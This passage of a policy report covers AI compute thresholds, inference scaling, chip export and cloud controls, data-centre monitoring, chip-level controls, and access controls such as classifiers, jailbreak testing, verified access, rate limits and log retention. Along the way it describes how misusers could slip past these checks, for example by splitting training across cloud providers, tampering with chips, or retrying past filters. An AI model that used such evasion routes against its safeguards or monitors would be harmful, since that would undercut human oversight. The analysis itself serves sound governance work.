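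Suppose one customer of the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model buys a million attempts of 50 million tokens each, for about $10 million at the average price AISI reported. The attempts use 10^25 FLOP, more than training did. The legal count is still 9 × 10^24, so the model stays below every threshold in the table, and neither the customer nor the developer takes on new duties. If the developer had instead trained the model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and followed the Code, it would have had to test the model at budgets misusers could afford before selling the first attempt.

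The Commission could still designate the smaller model if evidence showed that it matched the most advanced ones. That decision would depend on the model's capabilities or impact, not on how much inference any one customer had bought. California and New York have no equivalent power.

The Code's testing duty could also be demanding if the Commission enforces it strictly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' reports with the Code. It records tests on weapons-related tasks that count a model as successful if any of five attempts works. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, there is only a 4.9% chance that five attempts will include a success, but a persistent misuser could make hundreds of attempts.

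### Ways to stay under a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways in which a developer can build a highly capable model without crossing a training threshold, as Ansari summarises:

1. fine-tune a smaller model that already exists
2. reuse components of existing models
3. expand an existing model instead of training a large one from the start
4. use much more inference compute than would normally be efficient

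The Commission's guidelines partly close the first three. A developer who fine-tunes its own model must add the new compute to the old total. A developer who merges existing weights, or starts training from them, must include the compute used to produce those weights. The main gaps are the one-third rule for modifying another company's model and the exemption for parent models in distillation.

None of these counting rules affects the fourth method, because it takes no additional training. It is also the only one of the four that doesn't require a misuser to train or assemble a model.

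### Thresholds as a first filter

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) criticises thresholds more broadly. According to Ansari's summary, Hooker argues that they don't account for gains from inference and rest on the false assumption that training compute and risk have a stable relationship. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

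Training compute is a practical trigger for laws. It combines a model's size and the amount of training text in one number, which developers can estimate before training begins. Testing for dangerous abilities has to wait until a model exists. A high threshold also spares most developers the cost of compliance.

The experimental evidence partly supports both sides. AISI found that newer models could do tasks that older ones couldn't do even with large token budgets, so it makes sense to examine the most heavily trained models first. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, although both came from the same base model. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, gives another example, DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the European threshold, yet matched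 the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

A compute threshold that misses some dangerous models is less of a problem if regulators can reach those models another way. In the EU, the Commission can do so by designating them. The California and New York laws do not cover a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, however capable it is.

The compute threshold can also cover too many models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, drafters of the Code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. They doubted that 10^25 FLOP would remain a suitable threshold. Crossing it takes about $17 million in chip time, which many companies can now afford. Raising the threshold would exempt them, but it would also leave out more models that become dangerous when run for longer.

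### Lower thresholds and capability tests

Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of pre-training for most models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training prepares them for long inference. The lower threshold would apply to both DeepSeek-R1 and the 9 × 10^24 example.

The lower threshold would also reach developers who spend as little as $1.7 million on chip time. Regulators would have to define what it means to train a model for long inference. A FLOP count wouldn't help much, because this training added only about 1% to the compute behind the first reasoning models, by Ord's estimate. Ord acknowledges that a second threshold would make the rules more complex and the cutoff less clear. Since leading developers now routinely train models to reason, the lower threshold might in practice replace the higher one.

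Ord also proposes regulating models according to what they can do when testers give them a large inference budget. This would catch small, distilled and fine-tuned models that training thresholds miss. The EU could do this under its existing powers, but California would have to change its law.

Such tests can be inexpensive for hacking. At AISI's average price of about $10 per attempt, ten long attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost about $7,800. Biology is much harder to test, since the laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million and still couldn't rule out a useful effect. A regulator couldn't run trials like that on every model, so it would still need training compute or some other cheap measure to decide which models to test first.

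A test budget set in tokens would also go out of date. If inference costs keep falling 13-fold a year, an attacker with $1,000 could in a year buy as much inference as $13,000 buys today. It would therefore be better to set the budget in dollars or by type of attacker.

### Declared inference budgets

In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the most reasoning a customer can request in one call to a model, and test for dangerous abilities at that maximum. The proposal is meant to fix safety tests that allow a fixed amount of reasoning and so miss what the same model can do with more. Developers would prove the limit with signed technical specifications and logs that auditors can check.

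Declarations would take little effort and would expose cases where a company sells more inference than it has tested. But a limit on each call doesn't limit the whole task. If each call allows 100,000 tokens, an agent can use 50 million by making 500 calls. A limit on each account would come closer to limiting the whole task, although a misuser could open several accounts.

Caparelli Piochi notes that agents may make hundreds of calls per task, and argues that their combined inference can far exceed training compute. That can be true across all of a model's users, but it is very unlikely for one ordinary task, since even a 50-million-token attempt uses only about a millionth of the example model's training compute.

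The proposal also includes keeping full records of models' reasoning in high-risk applications. These records could help investigators reconstruct an attack, but they might contain customers' private information, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Developers of open-weight models can disclose a recommended budget but can't enforce it. Caparelli Piochi also acknowledges that the reforms don't cover distillation.

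### Rules for companies instead of models

A government could instead regulate everything that a large AI company builds. This would cover the company's small reasoning models and distilled models without a separate threshold for each. Ord cites Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) on this approach.

A law could also cover models that a company uses only internally. Ord reads the EU AI Act's threshold as requiring oversight only when a model goes on the market, so he worries that a developer could use inference during training to greatly improve its internal models without outsiders knowing. Ansari cites work by Pistillo that finds the Act does apply to internal use, with narrow exceptions. California's law is clearer, since it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use.

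SB 53 is only partly a company-based law, because a company with billions in revenue has no duties under it until it starts training a model above 10^26 FLOP. A fully company-based law would require paperwork for many harmless products. It would also not cover a small company that releases a dangerous open-weight model, or anyone who modifies a downloaded one.

### Treaty limits on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has proposed much stricter limits. According to Ruiloba Portilla, MIRI's treaty would halt superintelligence development until developers could build it safely. The last column below uses the same chip prices as before.

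| Training compute | Rule under the proposed treaty | Approximate cost of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Developer must declare the run, get approval and accept oversight | $17,000 |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Prohibited | $170,000 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | $1.7 million |

The treaty would ban training the 9 × 10^24 model, which no current law prohibits. It would therefore keep new models of that scale from reaching misusers by any route, including theft and open release. It would also prevent legitimate uses of larger new models, including defending computer systems.

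Longer inference would weaken these thresholds somewhat, because it can sometimes make up for a tenfold difference in training compute. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the thresholds remain workable but should allow for gains from inference. If governments wanted to keep abilities below those of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, they would have to set the threshold under 10^24 FLOP.

Post-training is harder to restrict without affecting much ordinary research. If teaching a model to reason at length adds 1% to its training compute, doing so for an existing 9 × 10^24 FLOP model would take 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the treaty's limit. A limit on new training also does nothing by itself about open weights that people have already downloaded. Lowering the thresholds would cover more of this work, but monitoring already starts at about $17,000 of compute, which many university projects can afford.

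## Controls on chips and cloud computing

Training thresholds work only if regulators know how much compute developers used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Governments can also control the chips by restricting who buys them, requiring cloud companies to identify who rents them, monitoring the buildings that house them, or requiring manufacturers to build limits into them. How well these controls prevent misuse depends largely on how many chips the misuse requires.

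### How many chips each use takes

The table assumes that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the speed used in the earlier estimates of training costs. Dividing a job's FLOP by that speed gives the seconds one chip would need, and dividing those seconds by 3,600 gives chip-hours. The table applies this calculation to the earlier 50-million-token attempt and to a service that runs the same model for the public.

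| Use | FLOP | Chip-hours | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 10^25 | 6.9 million | 3,200 for 90 days |
| Service for 10 million people, 100,000 tokens each a day | 2 × 10^23 a day | 139,000 a day | 5,800 all the time |
| 1,000 long attempts | 10^22 | 6,900 | 10 for 29 days |
| One long attempt | 10^19 | 7 | 1 for 7 hours |

Chips usually do several times less useful arithmetic per second when generating text than when training a model, because they spend much of their time reading the model's weights from memory. At a fifth of the training speed, an attempt would take about 35 chip-hours and the service would need about 29,000 chips.

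A reporting threshold of 1 million chip-hours would easily catch the training run, but an attacker could make about 29,000 long attempts before reaching it, even at the lower speed. A threshold of 7 chip-hours would catch a single attempt, but it would also catch anyone who rented one chip for a working day.

The public service is large enough for the controls to catch. In 90 days it uses 12.5 million chip-hours even at training speed, nearly twice as many as the training run. A company or state that wants to serve millions of people therefore needs thousands of chips for as long as the service runs, even if somebody else trained the model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites a Google report that inference took 60% of the energy the company used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021.

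### Export limits and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Export limits reduce the total number of chips in a country, so they mainly affect large training runs and large services. An attacker who needs ten chips for a month can probably find them in almost any country.

In January 2026 the US government relaxed its limits on selling certain chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory has to check every shipment.

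The Bureau approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to send to China, according to congressional records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. At the assumed speed, the approved chips could carry out about 270 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at once.

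Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. In July a US official told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chip had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also requires import licences. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries had arrived, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By then, Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the market.

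Nvidia has since stopped shipping Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in its third quarter. At roughly $40,000 a chip, the price given earlier for an H100, that would be about 60,000 chips, enough for 18 of the training runs at once or about 200,000 long attempts a day.

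An unknown number of chips also reach China through smuggling. Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that put the company's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion, or about 300,000 chips at $40,000 each. Diverting 1% of them would supply enough chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run in a little over three months, but far too few for a service used by a large population.

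Ansari quotes an assessment, made before the Megaspeed reports, that the diversion of chips was relatively small and the controls were mostly successful. Ansari also describes a mathematical model of export controls in which very strict rules speed up the rival country's own chip industry, while lenient ones allow persistent evasion.

### Renting chips in other countries

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* explains. But a Chinese company that couldn't import chips could still rent time on someone else's chips abroad.

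The US government acted against such rentals in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres and exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

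Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. Sales to US-based companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. Johnson notes that companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain the new licences.

The rule's stated purpose is to hinder the training of advanced models. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers and social media users. Because the rule applies based on the volume of compute, a Chinese company that rented thousands of chips to run a chatbot would presumably also need a supplier with a licence. Seven chip-hours would hardly count as a significant volume. The rule also does not target criminal groups with no links to the listed countries.

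### Whether reliance on inference weakens export limits

Ord expects chip export limits, data-centre monitoring and identity checks to become less effective at controlling the spread of AI as models rely more on inference. Training works best with all the chips in one place, but inference can run on chips at many sites, so more companies can supply it and governments have more sites to monitor.

The opposite view is based on the total number of chips needed. If each task took 100 times more inference, the service in the table would need about 580,000 chips instead of 5,800. A country might have an excellent model but too few chips to offer it to most of its people, or to run it on millions of tasks for its government.

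Both arguments can be right, because they concern users operating at very different scales. Export limits become more important against a state that wants to use AI on a huge scale, but an attacker with a few targets can still find enough chips. Even if each attempt took 100 times more inference, 1,000 attempts would need about 1,000 chips for a month, which would cost about $1.7 million at the earlier rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour. Few individuals could pay that, but some criminal groups could, and they could rent the chips in a country the export limits don't cover.

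### Identity checks by cloud companies

"Know your customer" rules would require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks already must. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required US cloud companies to verify foreign customers and to report when those customers trained large models. It also required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 chips at 10^15 each. A cluster of that size could finish the 10^25 FLOP training run in three days, but the 3,200 chips that could finish it in 90 days would have fallen well below the reporting threshold.

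The identity requirements added in 2026 are attached to chip exports instead. Under the January rule, the buyer must screen customers who use the chips remotely. The exporter must list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company is headquartered there, according to the Federal Register. The November rule extends customer checks to data centres in other countries.

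Congress is considering broader measures. Tang reports that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

Identity checks suit large training runs, because a single customer usually rents thousands of chips for weeks to carry one out. A cloud company could add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Ansari attributes this proposal to Egan and Heim, and notes that a customer could avoid detection by splitting the work among several cloud companies.

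RAND calculated that a developer could in theory have split the training of BLOOM, an open-weight language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Each job would use as much compute as 1,000 long attempts, so a trigger low enough to catch these jobs would also start to catch persistent attackers. But it would catch every customer who spent about $17,000 on chips too.

Checks on inference are harder to run. In the later survey of controls on inference, Ansari points out that companies would have to handle huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software. An attacker who uses a closed model may not rent chips at all. If the model's developer rents them and sells access by the token, the cloud company knows only who the developer is. Verifying users' names could still deter some attackers and help investigators afterwards, but recognising an attack in progress usually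 requires monitoring what users ask.

### Monitoring data centres and classifying their work

Large training runs can also be detected from outside the data centre. If each chip uses a kilowatt including cooling, 3,200 chips draw 3.2 megawatts day and night for 90 days. By contrast, one long inference attempt uses about 7 kilowatt-hours, less than an average American home uses in a day. According to Ansari, electricity records and infrared images can reveal large clusters but can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study gives the rate of false alarms. Inspectors can visit a suspicious site but can't watch it continuously.

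A large public service uses even more power, but its owner can spread the chips over many smaller sites. Power monitoring would then underestimate the service's size unless somebody added up the figures from all the sites.

Cloud companies can see more than an outside observer because they already record, for billing and maintenance, which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data passes between them. Researchers have trained software on similar records to recognise AI training, and it was 95% accurate across ten model designs. That may not be accurate enough for routine use. If 1 in 1,000 jobs were AI training and the software misclassified 5% of each kind of job, only about 2% of the jobs it flagged would be AI training. A company could avoid most false alarms by checking only jobs that used thousands of chips.

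Nobody has systematically tested how well this software works against customers who disguise what they are doing. Spreading a training run across sites also makes detection harder. Ansari cites start-ups that have pre-trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. In one run, INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised their results only once every 38 minutes.

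Ansari judges that classifiers can still tell training from inference, but warns that the two may become more alike. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because generating practice answers uses chips in much the same way as serving customers does. A developer's reinforcement learning could therefore be mistaken for a busy public service. Even a perfect classifier would not single out attackers, because it would label their attempts as inference, just like every other customer's work.

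### Controls built into chips

Manufacturers could build controls into the chips themselves. Ansari rated 20 hardware-related controls on a four-step scale, from ready to use now to speculative. Export limits, power monitoring and physical inspection are ready, but most controls inside the chip are not.

| Control | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | The chip answers timed signals that show roughly where it is | Near-term, in software |
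| Operation counters | The chip counts its operations and stops at a limit | Needs research and development |
| Expiring licences | The chip slows down or stops unless an authority renews its licence | Needs research and development |
| Slower links between chips | Data moves slowly outside an approved group of chips | Speculative |

A location check relies on the speed of light. If a chip replies to a signal within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Location checks could expose smuggled chips but not remote use, because a chip rented through the cloud stays where its owner said it would be.

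An operation counter could enforce a limit on training. In the 90-day run, each of the 3,200 chips does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. A limit just below that number would stop a chip before the run ended, but the chip could still make about 300 long attempts. To prevent even one attempt, the counter would have to stop the chip after 7 hours of work, which would make it useless to everyone.

Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults and would not resist tampering. Ansari cites estimates that secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Chips sold in the meantime would not have them.

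Under one licensing proposal, a chip would drop to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired. The training run would then need about 320,000 chips to finish in 90 days, and a public service would be slowed just as severely. One long attempt would take 29 days on a single slowed chip, or 3 days on ten, so the slowdown would hinder an attacker with one target but not completely block them.

Slowing the links between chips would hinder training much more than inference. One proposal would limit data transfer to less than a gigabyte a second outside an approved group of chips. A conventional training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas ten H100 chips can hold DeepSeek's larger model. Both ordinary customers and attackers could therefore keep using models as before. Training methods that need less communication could also make the limit less effective.

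Anyone who owns a chip can try to disable its controls. Ansari expects that a state could alter individual chips in a specialised laboratory, but not thousands at a reasonable cost. Controls might therefore deter secret training runs as long as inspectors could see signs of tampering. They offer less protection against a small group, because altering ten chips might be enough for its purposes.

Some of the obstacles to hardware controls are political. If the United States could switch off chips in other countries, many governments would refuse to depend on those chips. The controls also need the cooperation of the few companies that make advanced chips, and China is trying to build its own chip industry. By the time the controls are ready, manufacturers outside any agreement may be able to supply chips without them.

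### Accounting for computing by purpose

Regulators could also ask AI companies how they use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing in chip-hours and publish how much went to each purpose, perhaps every two weeks. The aim is to let outsiders verify that a company has slowed its development of more capable models.

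Each log entry would show who started the job, which chips it used and when. Entries for inference would also show the model, the number of tokens and whether the results from customers' use went into training. The company would convert different chips to a common unit and separate work that improves its models' capabilities from other work. An outside auditor would check the published totals. Alongside the totals, the company would describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classed as unrelated to capabilities.

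Classifying work by purpose avoids having to tell training from inference by how the chips behave. When a model generates practice answers for reinforcement learning, the chip-hours count as capabilities work because they help build a better model. But the company has to apply the labels honestly, and Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define. They also consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

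An error of that size could still hide a lot of training. If the error is 6% of all computing, a company with 100,000 chips could misreport about 13 million chip-hours in 90 days, almost enough for two training runs of 10^25 FLOP. Investigators could learn nothing about individual attackers from the published totals, which would count their attempts in the share for serving customers. Internal logs would be more useful because they would link each request to an account and usually include a transcript.

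Such a slowdown could also make inference more plentiful. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities work falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from about a fifth to 51%. New models would arrive more slowly, but the company would have more than twice as much computing to run its existing ones. If that lowered prices, anyone already able to misuse those models could afford more attempts.

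## Controls on access to trained models

The company that runs a closed model can read each request, refuse it or close the account. It can therefore single out an attacker who needs only ten chips, which controls on chips can't do. How much this helps depends on whether the misuser needs a few compute-heavy attempts at one hard task, many attempts that each use little compute, or a private copy that nobody else can watch. The table gives a rough assessment of the main controls.

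| Control | A few expensive attempts | Many cheap attempts | A private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Stop those they detect | Stop most, but each attempt is another chance | No effect |
| Verified access | Stops most outsiders | Stops most outsiders | No effect |
| Account monitoring | Often too late | Works well | No effect |
| Rate and spending limits | Stop only the most expensive | Slow them down | No effect |
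| Staged release | Delays them | Delays them | Delays it if the weights come out later |
| Weight security | No effect | No effect | Prevents theft, but not downloads of open weights |

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Since the training and the price were the same, any difference in what customers could do came from the access controls.

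Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic informs the user. In tests where the classifiers blocked requests outright, Fable made no progress on hacking tasks, though nobody was trying to evade the safeguards. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

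Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. This approach should work better against a criminal with hundreds of targets than against someone who needs only one answer.

Companies need to monitor accounts as well as filter requests, because users can try repeatedly. If a filter missed 1% of harmful requests at random, someone who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through. If the company closed the account after ten blocked requests, the chance would fall to about 10%. A filter is much more likely to catch a long-running agent than someone who wants a single piece of biological advice, because each harmful step the agent takes gives the filter another chance to catch it.

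### Verified users

OpenAI has moved from restricting what its models do towards checking who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access the company had by May. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less rather than to be better at hacking.

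In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers for approved defenders. The Blue tier removes the outer filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Red tier offers models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each option completed a set of advanced hacking requests.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
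| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary customer | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue tier | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red tier | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red tier | 95.0% |

OpenAI wrote this test itself, and it measures Sol's willingness to comply more than its skill. Removing the outer filters made almost no difference because Sol's training leads it to refuse such requests anyway. Sol's score on hacking puzzles jumped after identity checks, which suggests that verification can matter far more for less sensitive work.

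Applicants have to prove their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about how they will use the models. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful. This device may not help against stolen API keys, which attackers used in several of the 2026 campaigns, because a program with an API key doesn't go through the login page.

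Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program. Google checks an organisation's security history and ethical record before admitting it, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Only internal security teams may use the models, and the organisation must track how its staff use them. The programme has more than 650 partners, as KIberblick reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). If each partner had an independent 0.1% chance per year of letting someone misuse its access, the chance of at least one case per year would be 48%. Screening can reduce the risk from each partner, but each additional partner still adds to the total risk.

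These controls also hinder legitimate users. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, and OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate work. Anthropic's classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes people who never ask about security or science. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, so a biologist would have lost much of the benefit of using it.

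Verification eases this burden mainly for people who can get verified. Fairwind is aimed at governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology companies. OpenAI accepts individuals, but it doesn't let approved organisations extend their access to customers or build it into products. A small business that buys its security from another company may therefore get little direct benefit.

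### Limits on accounts

Rate limits cap how much a customer can use a model per minute. Ansari records that in May 2026 Anthropic allowed customers in its lowest numbered tier 30,000 input tokens a minute, and those in its highest up to 10 million. If all the tokens in a 50-million-token attempt were input that counted towards the limit, the attempt would take 28 hours in the lowest tier. A thousand such attempts would take more than three years in the lowest tier and three and a half days in the highest.

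Usage limits are a serious problem for a new customer who needs a thousand long attempts, but one who needs only a single attempt can wait a day. The limits do much less against someone who has stolen a large company's API key. They are also looser in practice if a provider doesn't count stored text that an agent sends again.

A spending limit of $100 a month would allow ten attempts at AISI's average price but would block a single $2,600 attempt like the one on MirrorCode. It would also block many businesses, so providers can use such a low limit only for new or unverified accounts. As inference got cheaper, the same limit would allow more of it.

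### Monitoring and privacy

Monitoring can reveal patterns that no single request would show. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that reaches them through other companies' services. The company says it needs the records to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its logs for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model, according to Ansari.

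An attacker who makes up for a model's weaker training by running it for longer leaves a longer record to examine. Keeping requests for thirty days is enough to cover most of the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed, but it works less well against slower plans, because a provider might delete the first requests long before the last ones arrive.

The same records can contain medical details, legal advice or trade secrets. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unclear how much of this monitoring existing privacy laws allow. The consultancy Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that safety monitoring now exists alongside possible government visibility. Anthropic has promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time a person views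 it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

A technical compromise is to leave the records with the customer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a system in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and answers stored on the customer's own infrastructure. This would protect confidential material better, but could make an attack spread over several customers harder to spot. Until the system is ready, some verified security customers can use Mythos 5.2 without the 30-day retention. For these customers, Anthropic relies more on checking who they are and less on monitoring what they do.

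### Staged release

Developers can also give defenders a new model before everyone else. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to defenders first (Riley, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, 30 September 2026) and opened it to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, went to selected defenders in late October. Paying developers and businesses could use it by 10 November (Kovacs, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*, 2026). Defenders had a head start of about two weeks each time.

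Two weeks is a short time for repairing software. In the earlier example, a defender needed 3,000 hours to check 1,000 reports of possible flaws and fix the 200 real ones. A team of ten would finish about a quarter of that work in two weeks. Anthropic gave defenders longer, releasing Mythos Preview to them in April and Fable 5 to the public in June. Axios reported that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August after tests found critical hacking abilities.

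A delay does little to stop an attacker who is willing to wait. It helps most if defenders use the time to fix flaws the attacker would otherwise have found, or if the developer uses it to build better safeguards.

Abilities that are restricted in one model later appear in cheaper ones. On Anthropic's test of hacking scenarios, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had made available only to vetted organisations. On a protein-design test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Restricting only the Mythos line would therefore no longer be enough to control access to these abilities, and Anthropic's verification programme for security teams now also covers Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5.

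### The US measures of June 2026

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. It also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

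Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. It said in its notice about Mythos 5 that a set of US organisations had regained access after the government approved it.

Withdrawing a closed model stops all misuse of it through the developer, however many attempts a misuser would need. It also stops defenders from using the model, and in this case they lost their best tool for nearly three weeks. An ordinary misuser may have lost much less, because open-weight models remained available throughout and, if Fable's safeguards worked as Anthropic reported, hacking requests were already going to Opus 4.8. The withdrawal would have mattered more if someone had found a way past the safeguards, or if an approved user of Mythos had turned out to be untrustworthy.

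Access before release could be more useful, because officials could find a dangerous ability before anyone outside the company had used it. Its value depends on how thoroughly they test, including how many tokens they let the model use, and on what they can do about a bad result. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the government would not disclose details, so outsiders can't assess the testing or the government's options for responding. AISI found that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If testing held up access for defenders too, a 30-day delay would use up one of those months.

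### Twenty controls on inference

Many of these controls appear in Ansari's September 2026 review, which covers 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Ansari found that 15 of them rely on technology that a major provider already uses or sells. These 15 include token counts, account checks, output filters, rate limits and procedures for suspending customers.

A commercial product isn't necessarily good enough for a regulator. For example, providers can already report how a model did on a capability test, but outsiders have to trust that the report is honest. Ansari therefore also rated each control against adversaries with different resources and roles. The table shows how many of the 20 controls he judged adequate.

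| Adversary's resources | Customer using someone else's service | Organisation running the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

Ansari rated 17 controls inadequate and three partly effective against a state that runs the model itself. A state with its own servers has no outside provider to keep logs, filter answers or suspend its account. The three partly effective controls are secure hardware that can prove which model is running, cryptographic signatures on a model's actions, and rate limits. The rating for rate limits looks too high. Ansari reasons that a state would still need a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale, but a state with enough chips of its own would not.

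Ansari, the review's only author, assigned the ratings. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven controls, agreed on five and was one step more cautious about the other two. The second person did not rate how well the controls work against each adversary, so the counts in the table are one researcher's judgement. The result for states doesn't depend much on the exact scoring, though, because whoever controls the servers can switch off most of the controls that run on them.

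### Open weights and stolen weights

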